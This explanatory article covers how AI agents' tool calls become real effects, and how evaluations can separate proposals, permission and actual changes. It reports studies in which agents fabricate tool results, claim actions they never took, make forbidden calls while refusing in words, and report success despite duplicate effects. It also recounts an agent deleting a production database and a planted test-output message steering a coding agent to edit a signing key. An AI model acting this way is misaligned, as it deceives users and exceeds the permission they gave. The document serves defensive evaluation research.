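# Separating what an AI agent proposes from what it is permitted to do in evaluations of tool-using language models

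## How a model's text becomes an action, and how agents are tested

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text to follow it. On its own it changes nothing in the world. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Ordinary software reads what the model writes, carries out the parts it treats as requests, and returns the results so that the model can continue. A few lines of generated text can therefore cause the software to send an email, edit a customer's record or replace the program on a live server.

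Developers test agents before they rely on them, and most of these tests measure whether the agent completed its task. To also determine whether anyone had permitted the agent's actions along the way, a test has to distinguish what the model wrote, what operation the software read from that text, who allowed the operation, and what changed as a result.

### The loop around the model

A developer who wants a model to use tools sends it a list of them along with the user's message. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, each entry in the list contains a name, advice on when to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal description of the arguments the tool takes. Any tool call in the model's reply contains the tool's name, arguments in a fixed format, and an identifier. The developer's application runs the matching code and sends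 the output back under the same identifier. The model then writes a final answer or another call.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works* in Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models. A tool call is text in an agreed format, and it has no effect until another program acts on it. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and these have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response. The model still only writes a request, but Anthropic's program carries it out, and the customer's software usually has no chance to stop it.

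The software around the model is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the word broadly, for the whole system that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run ends. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines it more strictly, with four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what text goes into the model, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. Code that blocks any call to cancel a whole series of meetings would meet the last condition, but a prompt telling the model never to make such a call would not. Under this definition, a loop that runs every call it receives would not be a harness. The broad definition suits a study of permission better because it includes systems without such a control, which are among the most important cases.

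Some harnesses explicitly separate a model's request for an action from the action itself. *Agentao* (2026) describes one that turns each tool call into a standard record containing an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the tool to which the name refers and some data for checking permissions. Execution is a separate step. The stable identifier lets an auditor match a permission decision to the corresponding call and its output.

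### One meeting, followed through

Suppose an office assistant built on such a loop has access to its user's calendar. The user organises a planning meeting every Tuesday, and she asks the assistant to cancel this Tuesday's. According to Google's *Recurring events*, Google Calendar represents the series as one event and each occurrence as an event with its own identifier and a field that holds the series identifier. The record for this Tuesday's meeting therefore contains two identifiers, and a program that passes the wrong one to a cancel operation targets the whole series.

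When all goes well, the model writes a sentence for the user and a tool call with the identifier of Tuesday's occurrence. The harness interprets the call as a candidate action, which is a specific operation on a specific event that has not yet been carried out. The harness may then apply a rule to determine whether the action is allowed, or a person may approve or reject it. In the simplest loop, the harness runs the call without this step. Finally, the calendar service makes the change, which clears Tuesday's slot and leaves next week's meeting in place.

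Any of these stages can fail while the others appear to work. At the text stage, for example, a model may write that it has cancelled a meeting but include no tool call. The harness then has nothing to run, no check has wrongly allowed an action, and the meeting stays on the calendar, but the user doesn't attend and her colleagues are left waiting. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined customer-service runs by three models and found that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it and then never issued the call.

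A model can also describe the right action to the user but make the wrong call. For example, the assistant says it will cancel only this Tuesday's event, but the call carries the identifier of the whole series. The format is valid and the event exists. The user is the organiser, so she may cancel the series, and a check that looks only at her general rights will let the call through. Tuesday's slot is now empty, as she expected, so she may not notice for a week that the later ones are empty too. Her request covered only one occurrence. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark with separate tools for cancelling one occurrence and cancelling a series, counts a series cancellation on top of the requested one as unauthorized.

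A faulty permission decision is harder to spot. Suppose an invitee asks the assistant to cancel one occurrence of a recurring meeting, in an office where only organisers may cancel meetings. The assistant's reply is accurate, its call names the right occurrence, and only that occurrence is removed from the calendar, but the permission check should have refused the call. The error can't be seen in the calendar, which looks the same as it would if the organiser had asked. If the check wrongly refuses the organiser, she will at least notice and complain.

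The last failure is in the effect, the change made outside the model. The text, the call and the decision all concern Tuesday's occurrence. But when the calendar service removes it, it also emails a notice to every invitee, including a client the user had meant to phone first. The user did not ask for that email, and the person or rule that allowed the cancellation did not take it into account.

### What an evaluation consists of

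An agent evaluation needs a task, a starting state, a run and a scoring rule. In the meeting example, the task is the user's request. The starting state is a calendar containing the series, perhaps with a second Tuesday meeting under a similar name to make the task harder. A run is one attempt, from the request to the assistant's last message. A program or person applies the scoring rule to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

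Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial and the scoring rule a grader. It also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and what the tools returned, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

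Testers repeat runs because a model's output varies from one to the next. An assistant that cancels the right meeting in 75% of runs will do so three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

"Harness" can also mean the software that runs the test. De Macedo separates the two meanings by time, with an agent harness acting during the task and an evaluation harness acting afterwards. Anthropic's usage is less clear-cut, because its evaluation harness also supplies the instructions and tools and records the steps as they happen. In both usages, a score measures the model and its agent harness together.

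A test also needs a sandbox, a place where an agent's actions can take effect without harm. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as a tightly controlled environment that gives an untrusted program only minimal permissions. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, applies the idea to agents. The institute's test software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The institute grades isolation along three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the model can reach over the network. When the institute released the toolkit in 2025, its main worry was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure.

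For the office assistant, a sandbox might be a copy of the calendar on a machine that cannot send mail. This limits where the assistant's actions can have effects, but it doesn't separate permitted effects from forbidden ones within the copy. The assistant can still cancel the whole series there as easily as one occurrence.

### Why the scores left permission out

Early tests of tool use mostly scored the result of a run. For *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions that an assistant could answer only by doing things like browsing the web or working through a spreadsheet. A program compared the assistant's answer with a single short correct answer, allowing for small differences in format. The score did not depend on how the assistant had found the answer. Mialon and colleagues left out actions such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, because they saw no easy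 way to test these on real websites without spamming them. When an agent only looks things up, the question of whether it is permitted to change something hardly arises.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customer-service tasks in which they can cancel orders and rebook flights. The agent has a written policy to follow, and a second language model plays the customer. A run scores one if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent told the customer everything the task required; otherwise it scores zero. The grading is based on results because the same request can lead to very different conversations, and a grader that prescribed each step would fail many good ones. Each task has only one correct final database, so a simple comparison can replace human judgment.

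In the meeting example, comparing the whole final calendar with the expected one would catch the cancelled series, because the later Tuesdays would differ. Checking only that this Tuesday's slot was empty would not catch it. But even the full comparison would miss a cancellation by an invitee who had no right to cancel, because the final calendar would match the expected one. It would also miss an assistant that cancelled the series and then restored the later meetings, even if notices had gone out in between.

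Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that an agent could return an order without the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still earn full marks. The customer's "yes" is part of the conversation, and the database records the return whether or not she gave it. Permission depends on what someone decided before the action, so a grader that checks only the final state cannot determine whether the agent had it.

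*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to build harder agent benchmarks, still uses a single check on the end state, for simplicity and to stay comparable with other τ-bench results. It notes that this check ignores all the steps the agent took to reach that state.

Broken rules that the end state hides are easier to measure in general than those that involve missing permission. Cao and colleagues took τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and had a language model judge each transcript against the policy. The judge found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. That range is not an estimate of unauthorized action, because the violations include invented prices, misquoted rules and unanswered questions. The researchers checked all 131 such cases from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them.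 Actions that broke the airline's policy, the category closest to missing permission, made up between 24% and 35% of the errors, depending on the model. The share that bears on permission is therefore much smaller than the overall figure, but far from negligible.

A fixed expected outcome can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Anthropic considers this a limitation of the test, which it is if the goal is to measure ingenuity. But the customer's satisfaction does not establish whether the airline would have agreed to let the model use the loophole.

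### Two ways to mistake something else for permission

One mistake is to treat a request to act as permission to act. The basic tool-use loop makes this mistake easy. In the outlines that OpenAI and Anthropic give developers, the application receives a tool call and then runs it, so developers who want a permission decision between those steps have to add one. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, starts from this problem and separates questions that a working loop tends to merge. For example, software may be able to interpret a call to cancel a meeting, and the meeting may exist, but the assistant may still have no right to cancel it.

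A model may write a tool call because of something it read in an email or on a web page. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) argues that such material can legitimately influence what the agent tries to do but does not authorize the attempt. On this view, the violation occurs when a call that the user's request does not cover reaches the software that executes it, regardless of what prompted the model to write the call.

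The other mistake is to treat a passed test as permission. Suppose the office assistant cancels the right occurrence in 99 of 100 sandbox runs. That is good evidence that it can do the job under similar conditions. A manager might reasonably consider this when deciding whether to give the assistant access to real calendars, but she must still decide whose calendars it may change and whether it must ask before cancelling a meeting with a client. Similarly, a tester's permission to try anything inside a sandbox does not extend to systems outside it. This distinction mattered in practice in 2026, when test runs reached real systems.

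## Raw output, candidate action and effect

A test needs three terms to separate what a model wrote from what happened. Raw output is the text or tokens the model produces, before any software interprets them. A candidate action is a specific operation, with its target and arguments, that software has read from the raw output but not yet carried out. An effect is a change to something outside the model, such as a sent message or an edited record.

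Many papers call the candidate action a proposal. Das (2026), in *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)*, calls it a "non-effective Candidate Act" and makes it a core rule that an AI's output is not authority to act. The document is one person's draft, tied to patent filings, and has no standing as an internet standard, but the rule states the idea well and briefly.

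Different strings can express the same candidate action. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) treats two strings as the same action only when the software would carry out the same operation for both in the current state. The state matters because a request to cancel "the next meeting" would cancel a different meeting on Monday than on Wednesday, so it is a different action.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

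Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools and asked them for data protected by rules in fields such as medicine and finance. Software flagged every forbidden call a model attempted, and a separate text search checked the model's final message for a refusal. In some runs, the model made a forbidden call and then refused in words. This happened in 219 of the roughly 5,800 runs whose instructions told the model to check that it had permission before calling any tool.

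The researchers scored each call before any enforcement acted on it, so they could measure attempts and results separately. When they turned enforcement on, all six models leaked less private data but attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. If the researchers had counted only leaks, they would have credited the models with an improvement that came from the software around them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap with 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models went on to make an unsafe call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

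### From text to lasting change

A typical harness goes through the steps below between the raw output and the effect. The authorization check, the component outside the model that allows or refuses a candidate action, belongs just before dispatch.

| Step | What happens | What a test should record |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Software looks for requests in the raw output | The unaltered output, and the call or error that the parser produced |
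| Schema validation | Software checks the tool's name and the form of its arguments | The result, and any value that software filled in or corrected |
| Canonicalization | Software rewrites the call in one standard form | Both forms, and the version of the rewriting rules |
| Dispatch | The harness passes the call to the program that will carry it out | The permission decision, and the call as each program received it |
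| Durable change | The target system changes and keeps the change | The state before and after, and everything sent out |

*StatePortal* (2026), a method for testing interactive software, shows why the early steps matter to a fair comparison. One of its agents describes the screen element it wants to click, and another gives coordinates. The test software parses both kinds of call, converts the coordinates, checks every value and turns each call into one action from a fixed list. It rejects calls that would take an agent outside the program under test, and it never runs model-written code. The software therefore allows the agents the same actions, even if they name them differently.

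Schema validation covers only form, so the mistaken call to cancel the whole series would pass.

Dispatch can change a correct call. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes five hand-overs between a harness and the program that runs a command. At each one, the receiving software parses the text again and may drop a quotation mark, merge two backslashes or cut off the end. The researchers replayed 47,828 commands recorded from working developers on Windows, replacing the final program with one that only reported what it had received. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 12.0% of the commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text arrived changed. Where the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases.

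Across all the recorded commands, about 2.5% changed. On Linux, commands that the harness passed to the shell as an argument arrived intact in all of about 167,000 calls. But where the problem occurs, an evaluator can easily blame the wrong component. In one experiment, all 13 models wrote a correct command to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. The intended message was saved in only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 the model wrongly reported success. Someone who read only the call and the result would conclude that the models had failed. Yang and colleagues recommend delivering each call in a form that the next program can't alter, and refusing any call for which no such form exists.

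At the final step, evaluators can mistake a tool's report of a change for the change itself. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the tool returns the message "accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, but the agent is not told, and the grader uses the success message as evidence. The score therefore measures whether the request had the right content.

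The remedy is to take a snapshot of the state before and after each call. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this and read the source code, and found that at least 5 of the 25 state-changing tools in AgentDojo, a security benchmark, did not work as described. For example, according to the description of the tool that cancels calendar events, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar. But the code only changes a status field, and the tools that list events still return the cancelled event.

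Someone comparing snapshots must still decide which differences count. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of four tool-calling benchmarks, found fragile state comparisons and wrong reference answers. Its own test system keeps the raw records of each run so a person can correct a bad verdict later.

### The rule for admitting a proposal

None of these steps gives a candidate action any authority. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, turns this into a rule for organisations whose agents may work for hours from information that goes out of date. Agents only submit proposals, and a single authoritative service decides which of them become effects. Salas writes a proposal as

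p = (q, S_b, D, M, E, a).

Here q is the task, and S_b is the snapshot of the world the agent started from. D lists the facts and rules the proposal depends on, and M lists the versions of the model, tools and checking software in use. E is the supporting evidence, and a is the requested action. S* is the actual state when the proposal reaches the service.

The invariant, a condition that must always hold, is that a may become an effect only if everything in D is still current in S* and the current verifier admits p. In the meeting example, D would contain the rule that only organisers may cancel and the record that names this user as organiser. If the user hands the meeting over to a colleague while the assistant is working, the service rejects the proposal as stale and the assistant has to start again. If someone books an unrelated room in the meantime, nothing in D has changed and the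 proposal goes on to the verifier.

The service can respond to a proposal in five ways: accept it, reject it as stale, reject it because it fails verification, recognise it as a duplicate and return the earlier verdict, or fail to decide, which leaves the action waiting. Only acceptance can lead to a new effect. After accepting a proposal, the service reserves an identifier and queues a command, then records a receipt once the command has gone through. A test should log the proposal, verdict and receipt separately because a command can fail after the service has accepted the proposal.

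In a small trial on one computer, with every action going through the service, 18 accepted commands produced exactly 18 effects. This supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how well it would work in a large organisation. The invariant depends on D being complete, because the service can't detect a change in a fact that D omits. It also gives no protection if an agent can reach the outside system without going through the service.

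### One form for differently worded requests

A verifier can apply a rule to a requested action only if it can recognise the action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), which describes a design for controlling what agents execute, gives an example of three requests for the same operation: the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production", a call to a tool named "deploy" with the environment "prod", and the action "release" with the target "payments" and the environment "production". A rule that blocks "deploy" with "prod" would catch only the second request.

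This can happen without anyone trying to evade the rule. A model's wording varies between runs, and different tools use different names for the same operation. A rule over raw wording would therefore allow an action in one case and block it in another. It would also be hard to audit, because an auditor who reapplied it to the same action could not expect the same result.

Faramesh first parses the request into a structured action and discards the model's explanations. It then fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with words from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. The resulting standard form has seven fields: the actor on whose behalf the agent acts, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the "blast radius" or extent of the possible impact, and the context. Faramesh hashes this form into a short digest that identifies the action in the logs. The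 authorization function takes the standard form, the policy and the state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny, always giving the same answer for the same three inputs.

The hard part is deciding which requests are equivalent. In one of Fatmi's examples, two emails whose text differs only by a space at the end receive the same digest. Ignoring the space is harmless in an email but not in a password. Fatmi reports that 10,000 repetitions produced a single digest, which shows that the rewriting is consistent, but not that it treats the right requests as equivalent. Rewriting also cannot settle what an unclear request means, such as whether "cancel the planning meeting" refers to one Tuesday's meeting or all of them.

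Systems also differ in how much of a request's history they keep. *AIRGuard* (2026) also reduces calls from different tools to a common form, but it adds the expected effect and the resource that most directly led the agent to propose the action. A policy can then treat a cancellation that the user requested differently from one that a stranger's email prompted. In Faramesh, the two requests could look identical because the standard form leaves out the surrounding prompt.

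### Reporting a result without running a tool

An agent can also report an effect or a result when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied this in 33,583 runs by 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The agents were built on older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash. The benchmark's reference answers only described the tasks. For example, the reference answer "Weather analysis for Mumbai" does not include the temperature that a correct answer should give.

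Gurram replaced the references with a validator that contains no language model. For most of the tools, the same input always gives the same output, so the validator can recompute what a correct run should have returned. A run is correct if it meets all the conditions that apply to it:

correct = T ∧ P ∧ S ∧ A.

T requires that the right tools ran, and P requires that they ran with the right arguments. S applies to tasks that change something and requires exactly the expected changes. A requires that the answer contains the necessary values and that the correct tool results support them. On 85 runs that people had also labelled, the validator disagreed with the majority label 18 times. One adjudicator compared these cases with the recomputed results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the majority label in none. The other two cases were ambiguous. The human labellers had agreed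 closely with one another, but they had seen only the task descriptions.

Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent reported a tool's result without having received any tool output. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

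Much of the fault lay with the parser, which accepted an action and a final answer in the same output, gave priority to the answer and ended the run. Of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call, 462 followed this pattern. The raw output contained both a request and the result the model expected, but the harness never turned the request into a candidate action. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a structured tool-calling interface. The fabrication rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

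The validator also changed the ranking of the seven models. An older scoring method, which accepted an answer if it shared certain words with the reference, gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4%. The validator gave it 5.6% on the same 306 runs. Gemini fell from fourth place to last, while o3-mini, with only 35 runs, rose from sixth to first. The two methods ordered 12 of the 21 pairs of models the same way and 9 the opposite way, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.14 (τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones).

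In another experiment, Gurram replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In cases where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed schema validation, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Schema validation can't catch such an error, because the wrong value is still in a valid form. Gemini-2.0-Flash rarely ran a tool, so the change barely affected its error rate, which was above 94% either way. The logs could show this because they recorded both the arguments the model wrote and those the tool received.

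### Hard cases

A shell command, a line of text that tells a computer to run one or more programs, can have many effects. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the side effects of a shell tool as "anything the command does". *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a common command that cleans up a project and rebuilds it. The command follows instructions in a separate file, so in one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. *CARE* (2026) canonicalizes each command, which means rewriting it into a stable form, and judges it in isolation before it runs. This does not help here because the stable form is the same in both projects.

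A command is a single candidate action, but permission has to cover every effect it would have in the environment where it runs. The system in *Shall We Approve?* saves a container's state, runs the command there once, and reports what changed to the approver. The container must be isolated from external systems, because restoring its files can't undo a message that has already been sent.

A tool that only reads data can still disclose it, though some tests treat reading as having no effect. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), read-only tools never count towards a leak, which works because they only search a simulated user's own mail, calendar and notes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorted 69 AgentDojo tools into 44 such local reads, 24 tools that write or send something, and one that fetches web pages. Fetching a page is formally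 a read, but an agent can put private data into the address it requests, which sends the data to the website's owner. Salas counts such a disclosure as an effect if nobody can undo it, and includes data sent to a model across a trust boundary. By that standard, even a local calendar search can have an effect if the assistant's model runs on another company's servers.

A message to the user needs no tool call. *PACE* (2026) lists the agent's answer among the places where data leaves the system. Suppose an invitee asks the office assistant why Tuesday's meeting is off, and it replies that the organiser has a hospital appointment. The text is raw output until the harness displays it, and then it is an effect. The harness can treat the display as a candidate action, with the invitee as its target and the text as its argument. But if the harness shows each word as the model produces it, the invitee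 may read about the appointment before any check has run on the whole reply.

A retry can make one request take effect twice. If the assistant emails a client and the mail service doesn't answer in time, the message may or may not have gone out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested such cases in 25,930 runs with simulated services and a ledger of every effect. If the service had acted and only its reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked for the effect before retrying, and they repeated it in 0.5% of runs. If the request was still on its way, they often checked, found nothing and sent it again, and 56% of runs ended with a duplicate. If the network delivered a single request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate.

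More careful checking cannot fully solve the problem of late requests, because the agent cannot tell a late request from a lost one until the late one arrives. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore also resend some late ones, unless it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long. A better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts so that the service acts only once. When every service accepted such keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

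An idempotency key must distinguish a retry from a second message that the user wants. A digest of the content alone cannot do this, so *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also includes the agent's identity and a time window in the key. A test must therefore count effects separately from calls. Li also counts effects that the agent later reversed, since a customer who receives a refund for a double charge was still charged twice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported success.

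Finally, a model may write a call that does not parse. If only a closing bracket is missing, a lenient parser can restore it with little risk. If the event's identifier is missing and the parser fills in the identifier of the whole series, the parser has determined what will be cancelled. The repaired call is a candidate action, because software read it from the output, and the authorization check must be applied to the repaired version. The model's score should still show that its output was malformed. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) gives such output no reward for a matching action during training. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* allows a test to treat such output as a failure or recover from it, provided that the test defines the treatment in advance, and warns that discarding unexpected outputs changes the behaviour the test is measuring.

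*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) suggests that a harness should run a shell command without requesting approval only if a strict parser interprets the command exactly as the shell will, but that it can use a more permissive interpretation to find reasons to refuse. This approach produces some extra approval requests for odd but harmless commands.

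## Being able, being permitted and actually doing

A record of the raw output, the candidate action and the effect shows what an agent did, but not what else it could have done or what anyone had allowed it to do. An agent's capability is what it is able to do, whether or not it has permission. Permission comes from someone entitled to give it. Exercise is the use of a capability on a particular occasion.

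Suppose the office assistant has a credential that can change every calendar in the company, but only organisers may cancel meetings. If an invitee asks it to cancel the organiser's meeting, it has the ability but not the permission. If the organiser asks but the assistant's connection to the calendar is read-only, it has the permission but not the ability. The organiser might also leave it to the assistant to decide whether a week looks too crowded for the meeting. In a quiet week, the assistant has both the ability and the permission to cancel, but does nothing. If it cancels the whole series when asked to cancel one occurrence, it acts without permission.

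Doing something comes close to proving the ability to do it. If the assistant cancelled the right meeting, it was able to do so that time. But a capability test usually measures what an agent can do repeatedly, and a model that picked the right identifier by luck has not shown that it can do so again.

### Capability, role and authority as separate sets

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives these distinctions a formal statement. K_g is the set of actions that agent g can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and environment. R_g is the agent's assigned role. A_{d,u,g} is the authority ceiling, the most that a principal u (the person or organisation that authorizes the agent) lets it do in domain d. The agent's effective authority at a given moment, A_eff, can be narrower than the ceiling but never wider:

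A_eff ⪯ A_{d,u,g}

The symbol ⪯ means that the ceiling allows every request that A_eff allows. Neither K_g nor R_g can set or raise the ceiling. If a new tool or further training enlarges K_g, the ceiling stays the same until the principal changes it.

Shajari gives the example of a language model assigned the role of research analyst. If it has a suitable tool, it can still construct a valid order for a stockbroker. The order belongs to K_g even though it falls outside the role, and if the agent's authority excludes placing orders, the agent is not permitted to place it. A role that exists only in the prompt influences what the model writes but does not block the call. *Can Is Not May* (Celebi, 2026) compared five ways of enforcing limits in 7,427 trials with four language models. When the scenarios put social pressure on the agent, the setups that relied on the prompt alone let unauthorized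 actions through 18.3% of the time.

Even an agent with the right standing authority may lack permission for a particular request. Suppose a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and it proposes one for $8,000. If the applicable policy also requires the compliance department to clear this order, and the clearance hasn't arrived, the decision is to hold the order. If compliance clears it and then withdraws the clearance, the decision is to deny it, although the agent's limit is still $10,000. Feasibility is another matter again, because the account may not contain enough money. A request q is eligible to go ahead only if

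Authorize(q) = Permit ∧ Feasible(q).

Whether an order is authorized does not depend on whether the account has enough money to cover it. An evaluator who sees only that no order went through can't tell whether a permission check stopped it or the account had too little money. Shajari tested parts of this design with a simulated broker, which shows that software can implement these distinctions but not that they prevent harm in other fields.

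### Words that change meaning between fields

In AI testing, a capability is an ability, such as being able to write working code. In computer security, the same word often means an object that confers a right. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, define it as a reference that inseparably combines the identity of an object, permission to use it, and the means of reaching it. A program can't forge such a reference and has to get it from something that already has access. Calling the reference a "capability token" is clearer and leaves "capability" free to mean an ability.

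Two Unix commands that copy a file show the difference between giving a program a file's name and giving it access to the file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes two names to the program cp. Since the user might name any file, cp needs access to every file the user can read or write. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files first and gives the program cat a reference to each. Cat needs no other access to do the job, although on ordinary systems it can still access the user's other files. An agent's tool call usually resembles the first command, since the model writes an event's identifier as text and the harness supplies access to the whole calendar.

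Security researchers also distinguish permission from authority. For Miller and Shapiro, permission is a direct right of access to an object. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, through its own permissions or through allowed interactions with other programs. For example, if Bob has no permission to read a password file, he still has the authority to read it when Alice, who has permission, sends him copies over a channel they may both use. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms in a small model programming language.

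The distinction between permission and authority is still hard to teach. In *Permity*, Nicol (2026) suggested on a security mailing list that the two words be merged because they are nearly synonyms in ordinary English. Mark Miller replied that people once treated heat and temperature as one idea and could not build a consistent theory of thermodynamics until they separated them. Alan Karp, also on the list, gave the example of a home page stored in a file that only the administrator and the web server may read. Anyone who visits the site sees the page because the server sends it to them. Someone who checked only the file's permissions might conclude it was a safe place for secrets. Authority therefore depends on how programs behave as well as on who has access to what.

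The word "authority" causes the most confusion, because writers on governance use it to mean a right. Bucci and Lu define it as the legitimate right to act in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, and Shajari uses it similarly. But for Miller and Shapiro, authority includes effects that nobody meant to allow.

| Word | AI testing and governance | Security research on capability tokens |
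|---|---|---|
| Capability | Something a system is able to do | An unforgeable reference that gives its holder a right |
| Permission | A decision that an action may happen | A direct right of access to an object |
| Authority | A legitimate right to act | Every effect a program can cause, directly or through others |

Miller and Shapiro's wider notion matters for agents because an agent's tools can reach other services. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that an agent with no right to delete a backup might still take on an administrator's role, retrieve a stored password or ask a helper service to delete it. Jarmak also recounts a practitioner's report, from spring 2026, that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds and that the company could not recover the backups because the same credentials gave access to them too. This is one person's account,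 but anyone can check their own system for the same fault. A list of the tools named in the prompt would not reveal it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, gives the classic case of a program misusing a permission on someone else's behalf. Hardy describes it as a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. It also recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in the directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

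The user could not have overwritten the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and it had a legitimate reason to write in that directory. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff. The compiler was meant to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which one it was using.

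Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to send output there. The staff added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. With capability tokens, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a token for it.

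Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, argue that coding agents are confused deputies. The harness has the user's privileges, and the model names the files and commands to use them on. In their example, a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests, and an attacker has planted a message in the test output saying that a signing key must be replaced. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a list of forbidden files might not include it. If the message leads the model to request the edit, the harness will make it with the developer's privileges.

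Before the agents read any file contents, the CapScope system decides what they may do. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software checks the prediction and stores the resulting permissions where the model can't change them. Each permission pairs a type of effect (read, write or execute) with a scope, such as one folder. When an agent delegates part of the task, the sub-agent gets only the permissions it needs. A sub-agent that runs the tests can therefore read the planted message but can't edit the key.

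Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three simpler arrangements on five small repair tasks. The attacker's action took effect in 33 to 47 of 75 runs under each simpler arrangement and in 3 of 75 under CapScope. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 without it. The model remained just as able to write the harmful call. Under CapScope, the model still names its targets in text and the harness looks up whether a permission covers them, so it is not a pure token system. CapScope also can't help when an attacker's message reaches an agent that already has the permission the attack needs.

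### Tools that were enabled but never used

A test can also confuse having a tool with using it. An evaluator who records that a new tool was enabled may treat the score as evidence about the tool, even if the agent never called it. Jarmak describes a task from a benchmark for coding agents that ran for 41 turns without a call to the tool under test. The task had passed every check that didn't involve running it, but it was useless for comparing agents with and without the tool. Jarmak's rule is that "usage does not establish usefulness, but absence establishes non-use." An evaluator should therefore record how often the agent called the tool, with what arguments, how much the tool returned, and when the result reached the model.

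*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, separates five levels of measurement. Exposure means the agent can see a tool, and retrieval means a search component ranks it highly for the task. Activation means the agent loads or runs it. Use means the agent acts on what it gets back, and outcome covers success, cost and risk. Evidence at one level can't replace evidence at the next.

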